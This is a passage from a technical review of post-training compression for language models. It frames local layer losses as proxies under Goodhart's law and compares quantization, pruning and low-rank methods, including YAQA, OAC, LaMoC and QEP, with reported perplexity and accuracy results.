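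Those thresholds are too extreme for any real search, but the same thing happens at ordinary levels of selection. In this example, the correlation between proxy and goal over all candidates is 0.89 and the average goal is 0. Among the top 1% by proxy score, they are 0.53 and 2.38, and among the top 0.1%, they are 0.46 and 3.01. The correlation falls because the selected candidates have nearly equal proxy scores, so most of the remaining variation in their goals is unrelated to the proxy. A monitor that stops a run because the correlation has fallen could therefore stop it too early.

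Majka and El-Mhamdi prove this result under the condition that G varies more than ξ. Without that condition, a strongly negative covariance can make candidates with higher proxy scores worse on average from the start. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the first formula gives an average goal of −0.25m.

They also give a heavy-tailed example in which large discrepancies occur mostly when the goal is low. The average goal falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the discrepancy has a *lighter* tail. Heavy tails are therefore a warning sign, but predicting how bad the outcome will be also requires knowing how the discrepancy depends on the goal.

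### How a boundary can turn progress into harm

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) study agents that optimise a proxy reward instead of the true one. They represent each policy by a vector that records how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. The policy's expected reward is the inner product of this vector and a vector of rewards.

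The vectors of all possible policies form a polytope, a region with flat faces. Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between two rewards as the angle between their vectors, after removing any component that cannot affect the ranking of policies. If the angle is zero, both rewards rank all policies identically.

Training roughly follows the direction in which the proxy reward rises fastest. Inside the polytope, this also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face, it turns to follow the face in a direction that still raises the proxy reward. The true reward may fall in that direction.

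A triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 0) and (0, 3) shows this. Let the proxy reward be x + y and the true reward be x, so their gradients are 45 degrees apart. The path first runs diagonally from (0, 0) to (1, 1) on the sloping side, and the proxy rises from 0 to 2 while the true reward rises from 0 to 1. The path then follows that side to (0, 3), where the proxy reaches 3 but the true reward is back at 0.

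Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy reward eventually lowers the true reward, using small grid worlds, randomly generated environments and tree-shaped ones. Their proxies mixed the true reward with another random reward, and ranged from nearly perfect to almost unrelated. The true reward eventually dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. The exact percentage depends on their choice of environments and proxies, but the experiments show that such drops are common but not inevitable.

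They also derive a rule for stopping early, which requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance through the polytope drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the triangle, with θ at 45 degrees, this threshold is 1. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance on the diagonal and 0.45 along the side, so the rule stops training at (1, 1), where the true reward peaks.

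The rule has to protect against every true reward within the angle θ, so it can stop too early. If the true reward in the triangle were y, which is also 45 degrees from the proxy, stopping at (1, 1) would give 1, while continuing would give 3. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Its guarantee also no longer holds if the real angle is larger than θ.

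### How much optimisation a proxy can support

Theoretical work from 2026 asks how far one should optimise a proxy that contains limited information. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study rewards learned from N comparisons between pairs of responses. They limit optimisation by allowing a KL divergence of at most K from the starting model. If the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed, the gain in true reward can be at most

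σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pN)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the probability that a response is relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also construct cases that come within a constant factor of this limit.

Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise the limit, and more data raises it only slowly. With p = 0.01, increasing N from 100,000 to 10 million raises the data limit from 3.9σ to 4.9σ. K should therefore grow roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data.

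An experiment tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As N increased from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gain closely followed √(log N). For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, but log N without the square root explained 99.0%. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that returns diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

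*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers much more capable optimisers. It proves that, under certain conditions, a capable agent can avoid very bad outcomes only if its proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true reward. Suppose that, in the paper's simplest model, 1% of outcomes are safe, each outcome is attainable with probability one in 1,000, and the agent must reach a safe outcome at least half the time. The proxy must then contain at least about 2,300 bits of this information. If each outcome is attainable with probability one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits.

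Weaker optimisation can still be useful. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the information budget, optimising some proxy by some limited amount beats acting without information, provided that the agent's uninformed options are not all equally good. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The theorem does not give a way to find the right amount.

### Compression has a shared optimum, but cannot reach it

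These theorems are about rewards and random candidates. What follows is reasoning about how they apply to compression, and not an experimental result.

A local loss of zero on all possible inputs would give back the original model's behaviour, and with it a KL divergence of zero. The proxy and the goal therefore share an optimum. (Perplexity on a particular text is a slight exception, because some other model might predict that text better than the original does.)

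A misspecified reward may not have this property. In the example with optima at (1, 1) and (1, 0), optimising the proxy perfectly leaves the goal no better than at the start. If someone rewards an agent for the wrong thing, the policy with the highest reward may be a bad one.

What causes trouble in compression is the budget, which forces some error to remain. Suppose again that a layer has two outputs and that the first matters more to the model's predictions. With errors e₁ and e₂, the local loss is e₁² + e₂² and the damage to the whole model is 9e₁² + e₂². Both are zero for the original. Now suppose the budget allows only errors that add up to 1:

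| e₁ | e₂ | Local loss | Damage to the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

As the local loss falls, the damage decreases slightly and then more than doubles. Without the budget, gradient descent from the first row would go straight to zero error, and the loss and the damage would both fall the whole way. The budget has much the same effect as the side of the triangle in the reinforcement-learning example. Real budgets restrict weights to a grid, a pattern of zeros or a low rank rather than a straight line, but they also force a choice between different errors.

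Because the proxy and the goal share an optimum, the most alarming tail theorems are a poor fit for mild compression. While the second-order approximation holds, a local loss near zero guarantees that the damage is small, so the largest possible discrepancy shrinks along with the loss. With an independent heavy-tailed discrepancy, huge errors remain possible even among candidates with the best proxy scores. This protection is weaker under severe compression, where the local loss stays large and the approximation may fail. Zero loss on the calibration data also guarantees less than zero loss on all inputs.

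Another reason for caution is that gradient descent differs from selecting extreme values. Selection would mean drawing many random roundings and keeping the one with the lowest local loss, whereas training the roundings with gradients follows one path from one starting point and may never come near the extreme candidates on which the tail theorems depend. El-Mhamdi and Hoang allow the candidates to be neural network weights, and they regard overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law. But they say it is unclear which probability distribution would describe weights that have already been heavily optimised.

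The same error also affects selection and gradient training differently. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. It ranks every candidate correctly, so picking the best of many candidates works just as well as with the true reward. Any error that preserves the ranking is harmless for this kind of selection. Gradient training also depends on the slopes between candidates, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that reward errors can slow it down even when they leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

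*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) divides a trained model's shortfall into three standard parts. In compression, approximation error is the damage that remains even in the best model the budget allows. Estimation error comes from using a small calibration sample instead of all text. Optimisation error comes from failing to find the best solution for that sample. Running the optimiser for longer can reduce only the optimisation error. A mismatch between the local loss and end-to-end performance is a further source of error, separate from these three.

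Maier and colleagues also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance without a mathematical description of the gap between proxy and goal. This seems right for compression too, since predicting the breaking point would require knowing the output curvature and the errors that the budget will force. But their main concern is general-purpose AI, where developers cannot write down exactly what they want. Someone compressing a language model can run the whole compressed model on new text and measure its KL divergence from the original. This takes computing time, but it can reveal the breaking point during the compression run.

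## Choosing which error the local loss measures

A compression method can minimise the error in a layer's weights, the error in its outputs, or the output error weighted by its effect on the model's final prediction. Measuring weight error requires no data, but measuring output error requires the inputs that reach the layer when the model runs on calibration text. The weighted version also requires gradients passed back from the end of the model.

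### Weight error and output error in a low-rank test

In *Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression*, Khilar (2026) compared weight error with output error on Pythia 1.4B, an open language model. Khilar reduced each of the model's 24 attention output projections to rank 512 and left the rest of the model alone. These matrices, through which each attention block adds its result to the residual stream, are each 2,048 × 2,048 and together hold about 7% of the model's parameters.

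Khilar's joint method tries to minimise the total weight error of all 24 matrices at once. It chooses a 512-dimensional subspace for every boundary between neighbouring matrices, and each compressed matrix reads only from the subspace before it and writes only into the subspace after it. The main competing method, Wang and colleagues' SVD-LLM, compresses each matrix separately and minimises that matrix's output error.

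The joint method had 37.2% less weight error than SVD-LLM but produced a much worse model. The table gives weight error as a share of the weights' total squared size. In HellaSwag, a model picks the right ending for a passage from four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Method | Weight error | Output error (× 10⁸) | WikiText2 perplexity | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 11.79 | 52.0% |
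| SVD-LLM | 42.8% | 1.93 | 50.17 | 43.5% |
| SVD-LLM V2, a later version | not reported | 1.79 | 59.72 | 40.3% |
| Joint method | 26.9% | 5.76 | 159.14 | 30.3% |
| One output subspace for all layers | 70.1% | 7.95 | 758.16 | 26.8% |

Khilar also calculated rank correlations over nine configurations, most of them variants of the joint method. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the configurations in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. The correlation with perplexity was +0.97 for output error and −0.43 for weight error. However, SVD-LLM V2 had a higher perplexity than SVD-LLM despite having 7% less output error.

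Another of Khilar's tests better isolates the choice of error. After the joint method fixes its subspaces, it chooses a 512 × 512 matrix of coefficients for each layer. With the same subspaces, perplexity was 159.14 (the figure in the table) when the coefficients minimised output error and 1,324 when they minimised weight error.

Tuning did not fix the joint method. Khilar found a mistake in the reference subspaces that some variants used. Using the corrected subspaces directly lowered the best perplexity to 140, but optimising them jointly for weight error raised perplexity to 171.

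Khilar's explanation is that the shared subspaces treat neighbouring projections as if one fed directly into the next. In a transformer, however, a projection's output joins everything else in the residual stream, and the next projection receives the output of its own layer's attention. Forcing both to use one subspace therefore makes each perform worse, with no compensating benefit.

The 37.2% reduction in weight error, from 42.8% to 26.9%, doesn't show that coupling layers lowers the error below what is possible one matrix at a time. By the Eckart–Young theorem, truncating a matrix's own singular value decomposition gives the lowest possible weight error at a given rank. Plain truncation must therefore have an error no higher than the joint method's 26.9%, so the 42.8% baseline can't be plain truncation.

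The evidence is also narrow. Khilar measured perplexity on one model, for one type of matrix at one rank, and the correlation comes from only nine related configurations. But the result agrees with Wang and colleagues' low-rank experiment on LLaMA-7B, so weight error looks like a bad choice of local loss for low-rank compression.

### How this fits with the linearity theorem

According to Malinovskii and colleagues' linearity theorem, perplexity rises in proportion to a weighted sum of the layers' squared weight errors. Khilar's results seem to contradict it. The following reconciliation is an inference that neither paper tests.

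The theorem assumes small errors, and Khilar's were large. For normally distributed weights, the best 4-bit grid leaves a squared error of about 1% of the weights' squared size, the best 3-bit grid about 3.5%, and the best 2-bit grid about 12%. The theorem's predictions were good only down to about 3 bits. Even the joint method's error, 26.9%, is nearly eight times that of the best 3-bit grid.

The theorem also assumes even curvature within a layer. Uneven curvature does less harm when a random rotation spreads the rounding error over all directions, but rank truncation confines the error to the directions it removes.

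Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its two inputs are uncorrelated with mean squares of 1 and 100. Reducing the matrix to rank 1 by removing the 2 gives a squared weight error of 4 and a mean squared output error of 4. Removing the 1 instead gives a weight error of 1 and an output error of 100. Minimizing weight error therefore means removing the 1, even though this produces 25 times as much output error as removing the 2.

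If all four entries instead receive independent random noise of equal variance, the expected output error is 50.5 times the expected weight error, whatever the size of the noise. Lower weight error then always means lower output error on average, even though one input is far larger than the other. Weight error can therefore be a good guide to output error when rounding noise is spread across the entries, even though it is a very poor guide for truncation.

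### Estimating the effect on the final prediction

Output error still treats all outputs and tokens as equally important, because it leaves out C, the curvature of the model's loss with respect to a layer's outputs. Restoring C seems to require second derivatives, but KL divergence offers a shortcut. At the original weights, its Hessian equals the Fisher information matrix, which needs only first derivatives:

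1. Run the original model on some text, and at each position draw a next token at random from the model's own probabilities.
2. Compute the gradient of the negative log-probability of the drawn tokens.
3. Multiply every pair of entries in the gradient, and average these products over many texts.

The case of two possible tokens shows why this works. If the model gives the first token probability p, the gradient with respect to the difference in scores is p − 1 when the first token comes up and p when the second does. The average squared gradient is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p), which is the curvature.

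Some methods use the token that actually follows in the text instead of drawing one from the model. This gives the empirical Fisher matrix, which equals the true Fisher matrix only if the text follows the model's probabilities. If the model gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.99 and the text contains the other, the squared gradient is 0.98, about 99 times the true curvature of 0.0099. Averaging over more text reduces the error from chance variation, but not the error from a systematic difference between the text and the model.

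### How YAQA rounds against the whole model's KL divergence

Tseng, Sun and De Sa (2026), in *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding*, build a rounding method on this idea and call it YAQA, for Yet Another Quantization Algorithm. For a matrix with m outputs and n inputs, YAQA approximates the Hessian by a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices,

H ≈ H_O ⊗ H_I,

where H_O is m × m and H_I is n × n. Take one weight that connects input j to output i, and another that connects input l to output k. Their entry in the Hessian becomes the product of entry (i, k) of H_O and entry (j, l) of H_I. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the two factors have about 34 million entries, compared with 280 trillion in the full Hessian.

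If compression changes the weights by Δ = V − W, the predicted KL divergence is

½ tr(H_O Δ H_I Δᵀ),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Setting H_O to the identity and H_I to the average of xxᵀ over the calibration inputs x gives back the layer-wise objective, apart from a constant. YAQA therefore changes GPTQ's loss in two ways. H_O describes which outputs matter and how their errors interact, and H_I gives more weight to inputs that affect the final prediction.

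To find the factors, YAQA holds one fixed, computes the best choice for the other, and then swaps them. Tseng and colleagues offer two versions. Sketch A treats the tokens in a sequence as independent, which gives many samples but ignores some of the ways in which attention links tokens. It starts from GPTQ's Hessian and needs at most three rounds. Sketch B keeps whole sequences together. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight matrix for one sequence, one round starting from identity matrices gives

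H_I = average of GᵀG / m,  H_O = average of GGᵀ / n.

Both averages come from a single pass over the data.

YAQA then rounds much as GPTQ does, but it can adjust weights in any row. GPTQ adjusts only weights in the same row, which all feed the same output. Suppose two weights of 0.4 multiply the same input but feed different outputs, and both must become whole numbers. Let H_O have 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it, so equal errors in the two outputs reinforce each other and opposite errors nearly cancel. GPTQ treats the rows separately and rounds both weights to 0, giving a predicted loss of 0.4² + 0.4² + 2 × 0.9 × 0.4² = 0.608. YAQA rounds one to 0 and the other to 1, which reduces the predicted loss to 0.4² + 0.6² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.088.

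Tseng and colleagues report a KL divergence about 30% below GPTQ's. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Sketch B are typical. The original model's average accuracy on the same tasks is 69.8%.

| Bits per weight | KL divergence, GPTQ | KL divergence, YAQA | Task accuracy, GPTQ | Task accuracy, YAQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.356 | 0.241 | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.044 | 69.3% | 69.3% |
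| 4 | 0.019 | 0.013 | 69.4% | 69.8% |

The relative gain in KL divergence is similar at every bit-width, but the gain in accuracy is clear only at 2 bits, where quantization does more damage. The advantage shrinks if both methods fine-tune the parameters not yet quantized to compensate for layers already rounded. In that setting, Tseng and colleagues put the reduction in KL divergence at 10–20%.

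The YAQA paper also proves an upper bound on the second-order error that YAQA causes in a layer. The bound gets tighter as the approximate Hessian gets closer in direction to the true one. The paper therefore calls YAQA provably better than GPTQ, but the proof compares upper bounds under certain conditions on the factors, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error for every matrix. The analysis also changes one layer at a time while the others keep their original weights, so it does not show how errors in different layers combine.

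### OAC keeps only the input side

*OAC* (output-adaptive calibration; Edalati, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler approximation. It starts from the model's cross-entropy loss, the logarithm of its perplexity, instead of KL divergence, so it has to assume that the original model's gradient is zero. Tseng and colleagues object to this assumption because language models almost never train to convergence.

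OAC treats layers as independent, and also the rows of each matrix. Every row would still need its own n × n Hessian, so OAC adds these Hessians up and uses the sum for every row. The result is the average of GᵀG, which is the same expression as H_I in Sketch B apart from the constant, but with gradients for the actual next tokens. OAC has no counterpart to H_O, so it can give more weight to inputs from sensitive tokens but not to sensitive outputs.

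Even this partial weighting helped at very low precision. Edalati and colleagues used their Hessian in SpQR, which extends GPTQ by storing the most sensitive weights at higher precision. At about 2.1 bits per weight, LLaMA2-7B's perplexity on WikiText2 fell from 11.09 with SpQR to 9.48 with OAC, and average task accuracy rose from 42.9% to 45.6%. On LLaMA-30B, perplexity barely differed (6.29 against 6.31), though accuracy rose by 0.8 points. Gains were sometimes larger at about one bit per weight. Adding the new Hessian to BiLLM, a method for that range, lowered LLaMA2-13B's perplexity from 18.54 to 13.15.

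### Including the error from quantized activations

YAQA and OAC measure how errors in the weights affect the loss, so they miss errors from quantizing activations. *A Unified Hessian-Guided Framework for Post-Training Quantization* (Toftrup, Federici and colleagues, 2026) instead weights the error in a layer's output, whatever caused it. Its method, H_Z-PTQ, also uses a Kronecker product, with one factor for tokens and another for output features.

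The same weighted error guides every step of the quantization. It helps choose the transformation applied to the weights and activations before rounding, the step size of each grid, the rounding, and the clipping range for the activations. Many earlier methods use a different objective for each step.

Toftrup and colleagues checked the measure on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct with 4-bit weights and activations. Across the model's linear layers, plain output error correlated only weakly with the KL divergence that each layer caused, while the weighted error correlated more strongly. Together with Khilar's result, this shows that output error can separate very different compressions of the same matrices and still be poor at comparing layers.

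To test how much the weighting contributes, an ablation replaced it with a GPTQ-style Hessian and kept the rest of the method. Everything was again at 4 bits, including the stored attention keys and values.

| Model | Original perplexity | GPTQ-style Hessian | Loss-weighted Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 13.16 | 16.83 | 16.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.14 | 7.37 | 7.06 |
| Ministral 8B Instruct | 6.97 | 7.83 | 7.69 |
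| Qwen3 8B | 9.73 | 10.42 | 10.43 |

The weighting removed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the perplexity increase on the first two models, less on Ministral, and none on Qwen3.

Toftrup and colleagues also tested YAQA independently and got less favourable results. With 4-bit weights in groups of 32 and a Hadamard transform (a rotation that evens out the weights), Ministral 8B had a perplexity of 7.13 with GPTQ and 7.22 with YAQA. On Llama 3.2 1B, they kept YAQA's Hessian and changed only the rounding rule. With one grid step per output channel, perplexity was 14.50 with GPTQ's rule and 19.12 with YAQA's. So YAQA's adjustments between rows, rather than its estimated curvature, seem to have caused the higher perplexity.

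The reason may be that these adjustments push some weights beyond the range of a fixed grid. Toftrup and colleagues' own rule also makes adjustments between rows, but it sets the grid steps while it rounds, and it reached 14.26 with the same Hessian. However, Tseng and colleagues found that YAQA did better on a 4-bit integer grid, lowering KL divergence from 0.038 to 0.029 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. How much YAQA helps probably depends a lot on the quantizer used with it.

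### LaMoC uses the gradient itself

Odema and Song (2026), in *LaMoC*, apply loss weighting to pruning and low-rank compression. They build mainly on MoDeGPT, an earlier method that compresses related matrices together, such as all the matrices of an MLP. MoDeGPT decides what to keep from C₀, a matrix that holds the average products of activation features. LaMoC replaces it with a blend,

C(γ) = γC₀ + (1 − γ)C_F,

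where C_F is a version of C₀ that gives more weight to features with large loss gradients. To build it, LaMoC multiplies each entry of C₀ by the root-mean-square gradients of the two features involved. It then rescales the result so that C_F and C₀ have the same total on the diagonal.

Suppose two uncorrelated features both have a mean square of 1, but their mean squared gradients are 9 and 1. C_F has 9 and 1 on its diagonal before rescaling, and 1.8 and 0.2 after. With γ = 0.5, the blend has 1.4 and 0.6, so an error in the first feature counts a little over twice as much as an equal error in the second.

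LaMoC uses first-order loss information to choose a γ of 0.5, 0.75 or 1 for each module. It compresses the model with γ = 1 and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each module's output. For every other candidate, it multiplies this gradient by the candidate's change in output and averages over tokens. A negative result predicts a lower loss than γ = 1. LaMoC picks the candidate with the most negative result, or keeps γ = 1 if none is negative. The gradient is useful because a compressed model, unlike the original, is usually not near a minimum of the loss.

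Across four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, with 20% to 50% of the parameters removed, LaMoC's perplexity was 0.79% to 6.79% lower than MoDeGPT's, with an average reduction of 2.46%. Its task accuracy was only 0.40 percentage points higher on average, with 20 wins and 16 losses in 36 comparisons, so the evidence for better task performance is weak. The perplexity reductions aren't comparable with YAQA's 30%, which is a reduction in KL divergence. KL divergence is zero for the original model, whereas most of the compressed model's perplexity is already present in the original.

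### Backward passes, memory and estimation error

Unlike GPTQ, methods that weight errors by the final loss need backward passes, which generally require the whole model and many of its intermediate activations.

| Method | Backward passes | Statistics to store | Main estimation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAQA, Sketch A | 20 million tokens, up to three rounds; about 20 GPU-hours for 10 billion parameters | H_I and H_O, about twice GPTQ's storage | Bias from treating tokens as independent |
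| YAQA, Sketch B | About 64,000 sequences, one pass; about 30 GPU-hours for 10 billion parameters | H_I and H_O, about twice GPTQ's storage | More sampling noise; only one round of fitting |
| OAC | 128 sequences, repeated for every block | One n × n matrix per layer, as in GPTQ | Actual next tokens; no distinction between outputs |
| H_Z-PTQ | 2,048 sequences | One input-side and one output-side matrix, plus a value per token position | A single Kronecker product; activation and weight errors treated separately |
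| LaMoC | 128 sequences, with gradients reused for all candidates | Activation statistics plus gradient matrices for each module | Actual next tokens; no gradient interactions between features; first-order prediction |

These compute requirements are flexible. Tseng and colleagues found that Sketch B still works well with about 2,000 sequences, which takes about one GPU-hour. OAC uses 128 sequences but repeats them for each block, so a model with 32 blocks needs 32 × 128 = 4,096 sequence passes. The repetition lets each new Hessian reflect the blocks that OAC has already quantized. For Llama 3.1 8B, LaMoC took about 3 minutes to compute gradients and 35 minutes to compare candidates, in addition to the 2.5 hours that MoDeGPT took.

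Sketch B is closer to the true Hessian in principle, but it can be the worse estimate when data is limited. For one of the matrices that Tseng and colleagues examined in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Sketch A came closer because the noise in Sketch B added more error than the bias in Sketch A.

Odema and Song tried to improve LaMoC's predictions by recomputing the gradients for every candidate. This took 37.9 times as many backward passes and lowered perplexity only from 12.30 to 12.28. Using no weighting also gave 12.28 in that test.

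They also compared LaMoC's choices for the MLP modules of Llama 3.2 1B with those of an oracle that used the best γ for each layer. Perplexity was 19.65 without weighting, 17.31 with LaMoC's choices and 17.53 with the oracle's. LaMoC's choices matched the oracle's in only 7 of 16 layers but still produced a slightly better model, because the best choices for individual layers are not necessarily the best combination.

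## Choosing the inputs and how much of the model to train at once

In a compressed model, a layer receives its inputs from earlier layers that compression has changed. A layer-wise method therefore needs a rule for which inputs to use during fitting and which outputs to aim for. It also needs a rule for whether to fit one matrix, one block, or several blocks at a time.

### How errors build up with depth

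Let X be the inputs that reach a matrix W in the original model, and let X̂ be the inputs that reach its compressed version V when the earlier layers are compressed too. X̂ is called the drifted input here. The output error is

WX − VX̂ = (W − V)X̂ + W(X − X̂).

The first term is new error from compressing this matrix. The second is inherited error, which would remain even if V were equal to W. Zhou and colleagues use this split in finding that inherited error dominates in 3-bit Qwen3 models.

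Any nonlinearity after the matrix scales both terms by its slope, and the result is the error that the next layer inherits. Arai and Ichikawa (2025) apply this step repeatedly in *Quantization Error Propagation*. To first order, the error at any depth is the sum of the new errors from every earlier layer, each multiplied by the weights and slopes of the layers in between.

The final error depends heavily on the size of those multipliers. Suppose each of 30 layers adds a new error of size 1, all in the same direction. If every layer multiplies the error it inherits by 1.1, the total at the end is about 164. With a multiplier of 1, the total is 30. With 0.9, it is 9.6, and adding more layers would never bring it above 10.

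To measure this growth, Arai and Ichikawa rounded the weights in only the first 10 blocks of Llama-2-7B. The squared error grew roughly exponentially through those blocks and kept growing through the unrounded ones.

Errors also stay in the residual stream. Let h be the original stream and ĥ the drifted one. A layer-wise method can reproduce the original output of every matrix in a block perfectly and still leave the error h − ĥ in place. Lin and Wan (2025), in *LoaQ*, therefore change the loss for the last matrix in each attention or MLP part to

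‖(h + WX) − (ĥ + VX̂)‖²,

so that this matrix also tries to offset the error already in the stream. At 2 bits, their full method lowered Llama-2-7B's WikiText2 perplexity to 214, from 6,875 with GPTQ. That is a huge reduction, but the model is still useless, since the original's perplexity is about 5.5.

### Later layers can absorb some of the error

Raw error can exaggerate the problem because the residual stream gets larger with depth. A normalisation step rescales the stream to a standard size before it enters each attention or MLP part. In a 3-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, Lin and Wan found that the raw error kept growing with depth, while the error after normalisation eventually stopped growing.

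In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (June 2026), Jing, Wu and colleagues tested how an otherwise unchanged model responds to a single error. They added random noise to one layer's output and tracked the relative error, which is the size of the error divided by the size of the original activations. They set the noise to 1% of the layer's output to match the effect of real pruning. In LLaMA-2-7B, later layers amplified noise added early in the network, but noise added in the middle or late layers shrank on its way to the output.

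With noise of only 0.01%, the relative error grew wherever the noise entered the network. Jing and colleagues suggest that tiny errors pass through almost linearly, whereas larger ones engage the network's nonlinear parts (normalisation, the softmax in attention, and saturating activation functions), which push the activations back towards their usual values.

This explanation is plausible but not established. Some of the shrinkage may be dilution, since an error of constant size becomes a smaller share of a growing stream. Rounding may also have caused some of the growth seen with tiny noise, because the experiments used 16-bit arithmetic, which can round a number by up to about 0.05%. Jing and colleagues argue that the smooth transition between the two regimes rules out a numerical artefact, but a constant level of rounding noise would also produce a smooth transition.

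The total error can grow even when layers absorb part of the earlier errors. In the 30-layer example with a multiplier of 0.9, each error shrinks at each later layer, but the total still rises towards 10 because every layer adds a new error.

Jing and colleagues used these measurements to decide how much to prune each layer. For each layer, they divided the relative error at the end of the network by the relative error where the noise entered, then pruned more weights from layers with a low ratio and fewer from layers with a high one. At 70% sparsity, this improved perplexity in 25 of 28 comparisons, and the three exceptions were all on LLaMA-2-13B. The largest gain on LLaMA-2-7B lowered perplexity from 30.55 to 23.19. A random adjustment, tuned in the same way, instead raised it to 36.72, so the ratio does seem to indicate where pruning is safe.

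### Which inputs to use and which outputs to aim for

There are three common versions of the local loss, and papers use different names for them.

| Choice | Local loss | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | ‖WX − VX‖² | Input-aware, dense propagation |
| Drifted inputs | ‖WX̂ − VX̂‖² | Shift-aware, symmetric, sparse propagation |
| Drifted inputs with original targets | ‖WX − VX̂‖² | Anchored, asymmetric, mixed propagation |

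With original inputs, the layers can be compressed in any order or in parallel, but each one is fitted to inputs it will not receive in the finished model. Drifted inputs, which GPTQ uses, fix this, but the target WX̂ already contains the inherited error, so the loss measures only the new error. The third version measures the sum of the new and inherited errors, so V can be chosen to make them partly cancel.

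In the earlier two-layer example, compression lowers the first multiplier from 2 to 1.8. If the second layer stays unchanged, the first two losses are both zero, but the final output is 3.6 instead of 4. If the second layer is trained toward the original target of 4, its best multiplier is 4/1.8 ≈ 2.22, which removes the error.

Real layers can rarely do this. If pruning has removed an input feature, V can rebuild its contribution only as far as the remaining features predict it. Those predictions come from the calibration data, and some will reflect chance patterns in a small sample.

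### Quantization Error Propagation

Arai and Ichikawa's method, QEP, uses the third loss. If V could be any matrix, the best choice would be

W* = W + W(X − X̂)X̂ᵀ(X̂X̂ᵀ)⁻¹.

The added term is a least-squares prediction of the inherited error, based on the drifted inputs. QEP first computes W*, then passes it to an ordinary quantization method in place of W. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the correction takes about 11 minutes, compared with 15 for GPTQ itself.

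QEP also multiplies the added term by a strength α between 0 and 1, where 0 gives the ordinary drifted-input loss and 1 gives the full correction. Lower values keep the weights closer to the originals, which limits overfitting. Arai and Ichikawa used ½ almost everywhere, but turned the correction off in the MLP layers of Llama-2-70B.

The table shows WikiText2 perplexity for Llama-2-7B without and with QEP. AWQ rescales important weights before rounding, and QuIP rotates the weights first.

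| Method | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 6.12 → 6.02 | 540 → 17.3 | 17,784 → 97,154 |
| GPTQ | 6.08 → 5.93 | 10.88 → 7.90 | 13,051 → 7,214 |
| AWQ | 5.83 → 5.76 | 15.30 → 11.13 | 199,449 → 229,888 |
| QuIP | 8.43 → 5.75 | 12.05 → 6.15 | 65.6 → 12.0 |

At 4 bits there is usually little inherited error to correct, and the gains from QEP are small except with QuIP. At 3 bits they are large for every method. At 2 bits, QEP recovers much of the lost accuracy only with QuIP, whose average on three tasks rises from 46.7% to 59.3%, against 76.0% for the original model. The other three methods produce broken models with or without QEP, and QEP sometimes makes their perplexity worse. Arai and Ichikawa prove that, under certain conditions, the correction cannot increase the final output error, but the proof keeps only first-order terms in the weight errors, which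 are probably too large at 2 bits for that approximation to hold.

### Why a partial correction often works better

Cha, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Calibration with Successive Rounding for Post-Training Quantization*, blend the two kinds of input to set the target:

‖W(αX + (1 − α)X̂) − VX̂‖².

If V is not restricted to a grid, the best V equals QEP's corrected matrix at strength α. Cha and colleagues quantized Llama-2-7B with different values of α and measured the accumulated error. The full correction (α = 1) gave the lowest error on the calibration text, but intermediate values gave lower error on held-out text.

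Lin and Wan report something similar for GPTAQ, an extension of GPTQ that uses original targets. At full strength, GPTAQ did worse than plain GPTQ, so its developers added a strength parameter to their code. In Lin and Wan's own method, the best strength was around 0.4 to 0.6.

Even a reduced correction does not always help. At 3 bits with one scale per 128 weights, Cha and colleagues found that GPTAQ lowered Llama-3-8B's perplexity from GPTQ's 9.87 to 9.07. With one scale per row, which is harder, GPTAQ raised it from 24.80 to 33.47. Their own method reached 8.55 and 18.03 in these two settings, but it also rounds weights differently, so the blended target may not account for all of the improvement.

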